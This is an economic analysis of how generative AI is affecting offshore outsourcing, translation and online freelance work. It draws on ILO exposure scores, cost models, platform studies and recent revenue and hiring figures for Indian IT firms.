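The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, publishes an index of how exposed 427 occupations are to generative AI. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues built it for *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), starting from Poland's official list of occupations, which divides about 2,500 jobs into 29,753 tasks. They asked 1,640 people working in Poland how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks from their own fields. Experts reviewed many of the answers and discussed the ones they disagreed with. An AI model then used the adjusted ratings as examples to score other tasks on a scale from 0 to 1.

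An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. The standard deviation shows how much the tasks differ from one another.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Statistical, finance and insurance clerks | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Contact-centre salespersons | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Web and multimedia developers | 0.60 | 0.08 |
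| Contact-centre information clerks | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Applications programmers | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Software developers | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Medical records technicians | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| IT user support technicians | 0.47 | 0.19 |

The ILO puts an occupation in its highest exposure group if its tasks' average exposure score is at least 0.6 and the average minus the standard deviation is at least 0.5. Data entry clerks qualify easily. Contact-centre information clerks, who answer customers' questions, miss the group by 0.02, a gap too small to mean much. A Filipino who solves software problems by chat might instead count as a user support technician, an occupation with a lower average and much more variation between tasks.

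The classification does not record how long each task takes, so the index gives all tasks equal weight. Averaging also treats tasks as independent. If a refund has to wait for a supervisor's approval, automating the other steps may save the customer little time.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) define exposure in *The Jagged Global Economy* as the working time that current AI could save. An influential American measure counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and its scores closely match the ILO's. The score is the same whether an employer uses that saving to halve the staff or to double the output. Gmyrek and colleagues give the example of bank tellers in the 1990s. Cash machines took over routine withdrawals, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and needed more tellers.

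Murugan and colleagues also calculate an average score for each of 141 countries, weighting each occupation by its number of workers. The United States scores 0.323, the Philippines 0.252, Pakistan 0.225 and India 0.217. India therefore scores as less exposed than Pakistan, although it sells several times as much office work relative to its GDP. This is because the average counts every worker equally, and outsourcing employs only a small share of workers in either country. If everyone in Philippine outsourcing scored 0.58, removing the whole industry would lower the national average only from 0.252 to 0.239. A similar calculation for India gives a fall from 0.217 to about 0.213. National scores are therefore a poor guide to the risk facing one export industry.

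For an exporter, the exposure of its foreign customers may matter more. Murugan and colleagues adjust for exposure abroad in a similar way when they account for money that migrants send home. This raises Tajikistan's score from 0.222 to 0.300, because many Tajiks work in Russia, where more jobs are exposed. The researchers mention outsourcing as another link between countries but do not measure it.

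The same job title can also cover different work in different countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, find that even in highly exposed occupations, workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the main targets of generative AI. This may apply less to outsourcing, where a clerk in Manila often does a job that was previously done in the United States.

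### A three-part test

Exposure scores cannot show whether an American bank will stop paying for agents in Manila. The analyst can get closer to an answer by asking three questions about each kind of work:

- Does the client accept the machine's output as the same service?
- Does a completed case cost less, counting errors and supervision?
- Who handles the exceptions, and who pays when something goes wrong?

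The price of an AI system's answers is a poor measure of cost, because it leaves out the cases that the system fails to solve. Indigo buyers faced a similar problem and compared dyes by the price of a pound of indigotin, not a pound of paste. For a service in which AI tries every case first and people finish the rest, the equivalent is:

cost per completed case = *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h* + *w* × *c*

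Here *a* is the cost of an AI attempt, including supervision, and *r* is the share of cases that need no person. A person finishes each remaining case at a cost of *h*. In a share *w* of all cases, the system makes a mistake that nobody notices at the time, and each of these mistakes costs *c* to correct.

Suppose an agent in Manila costs the client $10 an hour and completes two cases an hour, or $5 a case. An AI system costs $1 per case attempted and settles 60 per cent of cases. The rest are harder than average and cost a further $6 each. Three per cent of all cases go wrong, which costs another $20 each. The average cost per completed case is then $1 + $2.40 + $0.60, or $4.

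The client saves 20 per cent, but the outsourcing firm loses about half its revenue from this client, because the client's spending on agents falls from $5 to $2.40 a case. Of the $2.60 difference, the client keeps $1, spends $1 on the AI and its supervision, and spends $0.60 on correcting mistakes.

Low wages give the exporter some protection. With these figures, AI has to settle at least 43 per cent of cases to save money in Manila. In an American call centre that charges $35 an hour, where the difficult cases also cost 20 per cent more than average, it has to settle only 24 per cent.

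The exporter keeps the remaining cases only if the client still sends them abroad. If only a few difficult cases remain, the client may prefer to give them to its own staff at home. Or it may want an outsourcing firm to take responsibility for the whole service, including the AI, and to pay a penalty when the service is poor.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a leading study of AI in customer support, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. The agents were largely in the Philippines, and about 89 per cent worked outside the United States. The company gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

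The company had a limited budget and only two trainers, so agents on the same team received the tool at different times, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's work changed after receiving the tool with the change among agents who did not yet have it, allowing for experience. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the result if they favoured stronger agents. But the effect was at least as large when the researchers used the date each team first received the tool, and a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

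With the AI tool, agents resolved 2.27 problems per hour, up 15 per cent from 1.97. Less skilled agents improved by 30 per cent. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' who didn't. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

If demand stayed the same, 87 agents with the tool could do the work of 100 without it. The data did not cover wages or total hiring, so they do not show whether the company cut staff. The large gain for novices might help newer outsourcing countries, such as Kenya, compete with the Philippines.

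A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a much smaller saving. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience over four weeks in early 2024. Alibaba gave about half of them an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The assistant shortened diagnosis by 7.9 per cent (about three seconds) and the whole chat by 1.1 per cent (about five seconds).

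Agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, which partly explains the small effect. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which they did after 38 per cent of chats. Alibaba had not changed its rules on what agents could offer, so a faster diagnosis did not produce a larger refund. By the same reasoning, a company could let software settle many complaints if it was willing to give the software the same authority as a new agent.

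The assistant seemed to help the weakest fifth of agents most, raising their ratings by 0.81 points out of five, while ratings for the best fifth fell by 0.28. Ni and colleagues suggest that the best agents began handling more chats at once and left customers waiting. The size of the contrast may be exaggerated, because an agent can land in the bottom fifth after a bad month, and ratings would then tend to recover without AI. Ratings for the weakest agents who had the assistant rose by 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the estimated effect, so the estimate attributes none of the rise to such a recovery.

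Both studies tested old models and kept a person in charge of every conversation. Newer tools can save much more time. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes advisers who once clicked through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now type a prompt. If handling time fell by 64 per cent across all cases, one adviser could do the work of almost three. The comparison appears to have no control group, and some of the saving probably came from removing clumsy software.

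AI also resolves some customer requests without human help. In Alibaba's service, a chatbot took every request first, and people handled only those it had not resolved. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought from a large international online retailer. It raised sales by up to 16.3 per cent in a randomised experiment. The retailer had offered these shoppers no live help before, so the chatbot replaced no workers. But the experiment shows how AI could meet new demand for customer service without creating work in Manila, much as factories met most of the growth in demand for nitrogen after the First World War.

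Uber laid off 10 per cent of its customer service team in favour of AI, according to Moon (2026), in *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied on a chatbot to cut costs but began recruiting people again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far (Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*).

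Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports a survey of 275 customer service and support managers by the research firm Gartner. Of these, 21 per cent said their organisations had cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 per cent over 18 months. If the others cut none, the average reduction across all the organisations was about 3.5 per cent.

That probably understates the loss of work for exporters. A manager who sends fewer calls to an outsourcing firm may not count this as a cut in the organisation's own staff. In addition, 45 per cent of the managers reported a hiring freeze. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that staff turnover in contact centres is 60 per cent a year. At that rate, a centre that stopped all hiring could lose more than half its agents in a year without dismissing anyone.

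Seven per cent of the managers said their organisations had rehired people after earlier cuts, which equals a third of the 21 per cent that had cut agents because of AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) also reports that, in some studies, roughly a third of companies rehired workers or regretted replacing them. Reversals are therefore fairly common, though most companies that cut staff have apparently not rehired. Those that do may bring back only some of the workers, or hire in a different country.

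Customer support as a whole currently resembles the market for natural rubber, in that AI can replace people for simple requests such as tracking an order, but clients still want people for complicated or sensitive cases. Exporters of support services may fare worse than rubber growers, however. Growers sold more because total demand for rubber grew quickly, and it is unclear whether demand for human agents will also grow quickly. Natural rubber also kept its advantage in aircraft tyres for decades, whereas AI systems keep getting better at the cases they used to pass to people.

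### Back-office processing

Back-office staff do work that a client's customers rarely see, such as entering invoices, running payrolls and checking insurance claims. A correct invoice record is the same whether a clerk or a machine produced it, so clients have little reason to prefer human work. The ILO's exposure scores also suggest replacement, since data entry has the highest average score of any occupation and its tasks all score about the same.

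Gmyrek and colleagues nevertheless lowered the average scores of many clerical jobs between 2023 and 2025. They had rated some tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, as high as 0.9. Two years of experience with AI tools showed that many of these tasks still took a lot of human effort.

Fang and colleagues also studied more complicated paperwork, in an experiment where a retailer used AI to help contest chargebacks. In a chargeback, a customer disputes a card payment and the seller may have to return the money. AI raised the retailer's success rate by 15 per cent, which suggests that it can help produce documents that outsiders accept. However, the data on this experiment were less detailed than on most of the others, and a higher success rate does not show how much labour the retailer saved.

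IBM's AI agent for human resources answers 94 per cent of queries from the company's own staff, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Work AI Handed Back*. The share of problems it solves may be lower, because an answer does not always resolve the problem. IBM is also tripling its graduate hiring, but the new graduates are unlikely to do the work the agent took over.

Companies publish little about the full cost of processing a document, and much of that cost depends on how easily they can find the errors. Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to enter an invoice, so 1,000 invoices take 50 hours. AI reads them all but makes mistakes on 50. If nothing shows which 50 are wrong, the clerk has to check every invoice. Checking takes about 17 hours at a minute each, and correcting the mistakes takes another two and a half, so AI saves about 60 per cent of the labour.

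Now suppose the software marks 100 invoices as doubtful, and these include 45 of the 50 mistakes. The clerk re-enters only those 100, which takes five hours and saves 90 per cent of the labour. The other five mistakes get through. A client will accept that if each mistake costs a few dollars to correct, but not if one could send a million dollars to the wrong account.

Concern about liability may do little to protect offshore clerks. Gmyrek and colleagues expect financial institutions to hesitate before letting AI approve mortgages. But an offshore clerk often prepares the file while someone at the bank makes the decision. If AI prepares the file instead, the bank can stop paying for the work abroad and still have its own staff decide.

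Routine document processing comes closest to synthetic indigo, because AI can produce the same output and clients have no lasting reason to pay more for a human version. This judgement rests more on what AI can do than on measured savings. Jobs that combine paperwork with specialist knowledge, such as reviewing medical claims, are harder to replace and more like the parts of the rubber market that growers kept.

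### Software maintenance

Software maintenance means fixing faults, updating old code and making small changes to a system already in use. AI agents can now do much of this work. The ILO's AI exposure scores for programmers rose between 2023 and 2025, but they reflect what AI could do at the start of 2025 and are probably too low today.

Experiments on software work have tended to measure speed on a single task. In an early experiment cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, programmers with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server about twice as fast as those without it. Writing a new program from a clear description is easier to measure than maintenance, where a programmer changing a bank's old payment system, for example, also has to avoid breaking anything that depends on it.

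Clients can check some AI output automatically. If an AI's software fix passes the same tests as a programmer's, the client has good reason to accept it, much as a dyer could rely on the fixed strength of synthetic indigo paste. But tests catch only the problems that someone thought to look for, and written requirements often leave out what experienced staff know.

The carmaker Ford had this problem in manufacturing. Illingworth quotes a Ford executive who said the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product from its design requirements. Bussewitz reports that Ford said in June 2026 it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. The same problem arises with old software if the people who maintain it know how it works but have not fully written it down.

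Checking an AI agent's fixes can cost more than running the agent. Suppose an engineer who costs $30 an hour takes eight hours to fix a fault, which comes to $240. An AI agent attempts the same fix for $20, and the engineer spends an hour and a half checking it. One fix in five fails, and the engineer then does the job by hand. The average fix now takes 3.1 hours of the engineer's time and costs $113, including the AI. Doubling the price of the AI would add $20, while doubling the checking time would add $45.

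An outsourcing firm that already maintains a system has some advantage, because its engineers know it and can check changes more quickly. The firm can also use the AI and sell the finished repair. A client may prefer that arrangement if the firm accepts responsibility for failures. But a client with enough engineers of its own can use the same AI and end the contract.

Software maintenance therefore differs from both indigo and rubber. AI can nearly match the work, but exporters can use it to produce the service they already sell, and clients may order repairs and improvements that used to be too expensive. Firms are better placed to gain from this than their programmers, because in the example a client would have to order about 2.6 times as many fixes to keep the same number of engineers busy.

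## Measuring displacement in translation and online freelance work

Freelance markets offer early evidence of whether clients stop paying people for work that AI can do. A client who hires a translator or designer for a few days through a website such as Upwork or Fiverr can try a chatbot for the next job without cancelling a contract or dismissing anyone. Clients also post a public description of each job, often with a budget, so researchers can count requests week by week. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), high turnover and light regulation also make these markets quick to respond to new technology.

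Conventional job vacancies were a weaker early indicator of displacement than freelance work. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), published five months after ChatGPT's release, found that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. Freelance platforms recorded clear falls in writing and translation work that same year.

### From translating to correcting machines

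Machine translation was taking work from translators long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010, and found that translator employment was weaker where people used the app more. Local economic changes could have affected both app use and employment, so they also used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences app use but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs, and found the same result. Frey estimates that the United States gained about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have.

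For years, displacement in translation mainly slowed job growth, so a measure that counted only job cuts would have missed its first decade. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until about 2010, then barely grew, and has fallen markedly only in the past five years. Their share of US employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak.

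Much of the remaining work is now post-editing, in which an agency runs a text through translation software and pays a freelancer to correct the result. One Czech subtitler told the Financial Times that a large agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal and financial texts said agencies in that field had cut their rates per word by about half.

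Suppose a 40-minute episode takes eight hours to translate from scratch. At $5 a minute, the translator earns $200, or $25 an hour. At $1.50 a minute for checking a machine translation, the fee is $60, so the translator has to finish in 2.4 hours to earn the same hourly rate. Careful checking is slow because the translator has to compare the machine's version with the original.

Many experienced translators refuse post-editing work, and less skilled people are replacing them. Some companies have begun to use machine translations without a human check. Translators who accept post-editing may also be speeding up the change. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes platforms collecting more and more data from them to improve the software.

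In China, too, the translation industry's output fell in 2025. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports that, in the industry's 2026 survey, companies delivered nearly 30 per cent of translation jobs by machine alone and about 40 per cent by machine with human correction. The dean who presented the figures warned against pessimism because they exclude technology companies that sell AI translation, but money that moves from translation firms to those companies no longer pays translators.

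虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), based on interviews with four Chinese translators, reports rates falling from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200. This probably overstates the fall, because the earlier range was for high-end work and the later one for ordinary work. The pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China also reduced demand. One of the four, who specialises in medicine, now charges up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017.

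Some British translators are also doing well. The Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) quotes members whose work picked up in late 2025 and early 2026, mostly through regular clients and recommendations. These individual accounts are evidence that good work still exists, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

### Freelance jobs after ChatGPT

For *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) collected almost 1.4 million job posts from a large platform, from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared posts for writing and coding, which AI could automate, with posts for data entry, audio and video work, which they considered more manual. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole platform equally, such as a weaker economy.

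Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 per cent relative to the manual group. Posts for writing fell by 30 per cent, software and web development by 21 per cent and engineering by 10 per cent. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent after image generators became available. Demand also fell more in fields that people more often searched for alongside ChatGPT on Google, which strengthens the case that AI was the cause.

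Data entry is an odd comparison group because the ILO ranks it as the occupation most exposed to AI. If AI was already reducing data entry work, the losses in writing and coding were larger than estimated. The study left out translation because Google Translate had already affected it.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed individual freelancers on Upwork. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report that after ChatGPT's release, copy-editors, proofreaders and others in text-heavy fields won about 2 per cent fewer contracts each month and earned about 5 per cent less. Designers suffered similar losses after the release of image generators. Within each occupation, freelancers with the best records lost the most, perhaps because AI helped weaker competitors produce work of similar quality.

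A 2 per cent loss of contracts is not directly comparable with a 30 per cent fall in writing posts, because clients on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied hired someone for as few as a quarter of posts. Many of the missing posts would therefore never have led to paid work. Freelancers can also make up for lost jobs by taking on other kinds of work.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, provide the most detail on which skills lost and gained. They sorted more than three million posts into 116 skill groups. They used an AI model and their own judgement to label each group by whether ChatGPT could replace the freelancer, help an expert work much faster, or do little. Their data run to September 2023.

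Posts for replaceable skills fell by 24 per cent relative to posts for skills that ChatGPT barely affected. Posts for the latter rose by 17 per cent, so the actual fall in posts for replaceable skills was 11 per cent (0.76 × 1.17 = 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues put it at 7 per cent because they subtract one percentage from the other instead of multiplying.

Demand for translation between western European languages fell by 23 per cent and for blog writing by 20 per cent, relative to unaffected work. Translation of languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which AI handled less well, held up better. Job posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, and machine learning work grew by about a quarter. But for skills where ChatGPT mainly helped experts, demand for beginners fell by about 15 per cent.

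### Results from 2025 and 2026

All three studies end in 2023, when ChatGPT was far less capable than today's models. Later data show larger losses in translation. According to the Financial Times, the Online Labour Index, which tracks several major marketplaces, shows that new translation projects fell by almost 50 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest platform figures. It is a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject. It reports each kind of work as a share of all Upwork job posts. The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026 for some of the categories closest to offshore office work.

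| Work | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |
| Virtual assistance | 3.39% | 3.20% | −6% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 3.96% | 3.80% | −4% |
| Customer service and technical support | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |
| Software testing | 8.12% | 8.70% | +7% |
| Mobile app development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |

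Writing was still declining more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Data entry, which had earlier served as a comparison group, was also declining quickly. In software, web development lost 1.98 percentage points while mobile development gained 2.27, so demand for programming shifted without an obvious overall loss.

Total posts on Upwork fell between early 2023 and early 2025, so a category could gain share even as its own number of posts fell. Chin and colleagues also find that the simple explanation, that freelancers lose the kinds of work people use ChatGPT for, fits only 43 of the 63 categories they compared.

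Fixed-price jobs that involve AI have budgets about 52 percent higher than those of other jobs in the same field and month. On hourly contracts for AI work, clients buy about 41 percent more hours but offer only 1.5 percent more per hour, so freelancers who win these jobs gain mainly by selling more of their time.

### Lower prices, fewer jobs or a move elsewhere

A freelancer's income can fall because clients pay less for each job or because they buy fewer jobs. Teutloff and colleagues find a clear fall of about 24 per cent in the number of jobs in replaceable work, and about 22 per cent more applicants for each remaining post. They also estimate that the average budget fell by 12 per cent, but the margin of error only just includes zero, and they conclude that budgets did not change. If both central estimates are right, budgeted spending on replaceable work fell by about a third relative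 to unaffected work (0.76 × 0.88 = 0.67).

In the published version of their study, Demirci and colleagues find that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and offered higher pay. Average pay can rise in this way even if prices fall. Suppose clients post five simple jobs at $20 and five complex ones at $100, for an average of $60. If four of the simple jobs disappear and the complex ones drop to $90, the average rises to about $78, although no job pays more than before. Rates for the same task are a better guide to prices, and the translators' accounts suggest that those rates have fallen steeply.

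Clients moving to other platforms is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because posts for unaffected skills rose on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied. Moves between the marketplaces in the Online Labour Index would not have lowered its total either. Direct hiring is harder to rule out, because platform data would miss it. Two of the four translators interviewed for 虎嗅网 now look for clients who will hire them without an agency.

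*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Yiu and colleagues in which freelancers bid on fewer jobs and changed the kinds of work they applied for, and some left the platform. An average that covers only freelancers who stayed would understate the harm.

### Why freelancers adopt a tool that lowers their prices

Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. In what Hasan calls the "adoption bind", freelancers use AI to keep up, but the price of their work falls when competitors and clients use it too.

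In a hypothetical market, ten designers each sell ten logos a week at $5, earning $50 each. One starts using AI and sells 30 logos a week at $4, earning $120. The others lose customers and adopt AI as well. If clients still want only about 100 logos a week and competition pushes the price down to $2, each designer earns about $20. A designer who gives up AI and still needs $5 a logo will sell none. At the $2 price, the designers as a group would earn more than they did before AI only if clients bought more than two and a half times as many logos.

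In interviews, one participant recalled an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, and said people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then template websites and AI. Another said that when she asked a client why they had offered less, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." The client did not have to prove it, so AI can lower a price even when a person still does the work.

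Twenty-five of the 30 participants were students, and 18 helped to support their families. Of the 16 who described replacement, 11 thought it mainly threatened other people, such as beginners, those doing basic tasks or workers in another field. The belief makes learning to use AI look like protection. It may be too optimistic for people who sell writing or design, because Hui and colleagues found larger losses among top-rated freelancers. Beginners are losing the simple jobs that used to give them experience.

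Hasan found participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so the counts do not represent Bangladeshi freelancers as a whole. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The adoption bind is a plausible explanation, but it still needs testing against the prices clients pay for the same task over time.

### How far this applies to outsourcing contracts

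The early losses were concentrated in short jobs. Teutloff and colleagues estimated the change in posts for replaceable work, relative to unaffected work, by how long the client expected the job to take:

| Expected length | Change in posts |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% |

Only the first estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the others are too imprecise to rule out moderate losses. Outsourcing contracts often run for years and cover many connected tasks, and their prices adjust slowly, so a 25 per cent fall in short freelance jobs does not imply a similar fall in outsourcing revenue. A bank has to connect AI to its own systems and decide who is liable for mistakes, whereas someone who wants a blog post needs only a chatbot. But the bank stands to save far more money, so these obstacles may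 only delay the switch to AI.

Teutloff and colleagues report that freelancers in high-wage countries typically did work that AI could replace, while those in middle-income countries often did work that AI helped with. The first losses therefore probably fell less heavily on countries such as India and the Philippines than the headline figures suggest. That advantage may not last, because much of the work that AI helped with in 2023 was programming, which AI agents can now often do themselves.

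Translation agencies are probably the closest parallel to outsourcing firms, because both stand between the client and the worker. Many agencies kept their customers, bought translation software and cut what they paid translators. An outsourcing firm in Manila could likewise keep a contract while spending less on local wages, and the Philippines would lose income even if the firm's sales did not fall. The firm cannot cut its employees' pay as easily as an agency cuts a freelancer's rate, so the loss is more likely to appear first as a hiring freeze.

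## Reading the figures from India and the Philippines so far

Outsourcing revenue and employment are still growing in India and the Philippines, but more slowly than a few years ago, and Indian firms are charging less for the same work. An analyst has to read prices, revenue, headcount and hiring separately, because they can move in different directions. A firm that charges less may sell more work, and a firm that stops hiring still employs its existing staff.

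### Prices in India

Clients usually negotiate a discount when they renew an outsourcing contract. The bank Nomura says this discount was typically 15 to 25 per cent before AI and that AI-related savings have now reached 25 to 40 per cent, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The cuts have been deepest in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services (running clients' servers and networks).

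Nomura expects AI price deflation to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3 to 4 per cent in the year to March 2027. That is much less than the discounts, because only some contracts come up for renewal each year and clients would have received some discount without AI. At the midpoints, AI has raised the discount by 12.5 percentage points, from 20 to 32.5 per cent. If companies repriced 28 per cent of their business in a year, the extra discount would lower total revenue by 3.5 per cent. Contracts lasting three to four years would produce about that much repricing, so Nomura's forecast is consistent with the discounts.

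Nomura thinks the drag could begin to ease within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already been through one round of price cuts. Comments from TCS, Infosys and their American competitor Cognizant suggest that price deflation has stopped accelerating. But AI agents have improved a great deal since the first contracts were repriced, so clients have good reason to ask for a second cut. If prices do stop falling, companies' revenue will grow faster again, but from a lower level, because they will not get the old prices back.

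Managers give conflicting accounts of prices. TCS describes pricing across its whole business as broadly stable (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion*). Venu Lambu, who runs the IT company LTM, says firms are competing for large traditional contracts at prices that become "a bit unmanageable" (Business Standard, 2026, *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown*). They could both be right, because TCS earns higher margins on AI work than on the rest of its business, so growth in AI work can hold up the average while maintenance gets cheaper.

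### Revenue in India

TCS, India's largest IT services company, had revenue of $7.642 billion in July to September 2026, up 2.4 per cent from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). In rupees, revenue rose 11.2 per cent. The company's accounts imply an exchange rate of about 96 rupees to the dollar, compared with 88 a year earlier.

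Companies also report growth in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rate changes. The table combines figures from *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) and *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Company | Revenue growth on the year | Revenue growth on the quarter | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
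| TCS | 2.8% | 0.5% | 24.0% |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21.0% |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Wipro | 0.6% | 0% | 16.5% |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | – | 14.8% |

If AI price deflation reduced TCS's revenue by 3.5 per cent, Nomura's estimate for the sector, its revenue would otherwise have grown by about 6 per cent. TCS was therefore probably selling more work at lower prices, though the lower prices did not necessarily attract the extra work.

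Some of the industry's growth also came from buying other companies. BNP Paribas India analysed the results of 15 firms and found that their forecast cuts were larger when acquisitions were excluded. It expects revenue without acquisitions to be lower in the year to March 2027 than in the previous year, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Infosys now forecasts growth of only 1 to 2 per cent.

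India's official export figures look much stronger. Monthly data in webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026) add up to services exports of $113 billion for July to September, about 11 per cent more than a year earlier. Growth slowed from 13.7 per cent in August to 7.2 per cent in September, but the figures are provisional and one month does not establish a trend. The total includes GCCs, smaller IT firms, and services such as transport and tourism, so it can grow quickly even if the largest outsourcing companies barely grow.

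The Reserve Bank of India's annual survey covers software and related office services more closely. Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025-26* (2026) reports that growth was up from 7.3 per cent the previous year. The American share of these exports also rose, from 52.9 to 54.1 per cent. Up to March 2026, India's software exports as a whole were not suffering a substitution shock.

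India's services imports grew by about 18 per cent in July to September, faster than its services exports, so the surplus rose by only 5 per cent. Payments for foreign AI and cloud computing may account for some of the growth in imports. But services imports also include freight, and war in the Middle East has disrupted shipping, so the total cannot show how much Indian firms are paying to rent AI.

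### New AI revenue or replaced work

TCS's AI revenue reached an annual rate of $3.1 billion in July to September, up from $2.6 billion in the previous quarter, an increase of about $125 million in quarterly revenue. The company's total revenue rose by only 0.2 per cent, or about $15 million, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026). Its other revenue must therefore have fallen by about $110 million, or 1.6 per cent, from the previous quarter.

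Infosys shows the same pattern. AI rose from 8.2 to 10.5 per cent of its revenue in one quarter (Gandharv, 2026, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*). Total revenue grew by 1.2 per cent, so non-AI revenue fell by about 1.3 per cent.

Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) suggests that AI projects may have replaced older work. But clients may have cut the older work for unrelated reasons, or the companies may have relabelled existing contracts as AI work once their staff used AI tools on them. Outsiders cannot easily rule out relabelling because TCS and Infosys measure AI revenue differently.

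Some of the AI revenue is surely new. TCS's clients increasingly want systems for monitoring and controlling AI agents, which few of them needed before they had agents. But most of the recent growth in AI revenue seems to have offset losses elsewhere in the same companies. This revenue may also support fewer jobs, if the AI projects need fewer staff than the maintenance contracts they replaced.

### Headcount and hiring in India

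India's five largest IT companies employed 16,055 more people at the end of September 2026 than six months earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They added only 3,097 in the same half of 2025, but TCS was laying off nearly 20,000 people then, so the improvement looks larger than it was. TCS also accounts for 13,537 of the 16,055, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). The other four companies together added only about 2,500.

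Quarterly headcount also rises and falls with the academic year, because many graduates start work between July and December. HCLTech lost 3,292 employees in one quarter and gained 6,450 in the next, according to Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Its workforce grew by 1.6 per cent over the year. Infosys added 4,480 people in the latest quarter but only 551 (0.2 per cent) over the year, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

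The staffing firm Xpheno found that IT and engineering staff at major technology companies fell 3 per cent in 2026, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Xpheno may be counting different companies or a narrower group of employees. For the big five, the companies' own totals are the better source.

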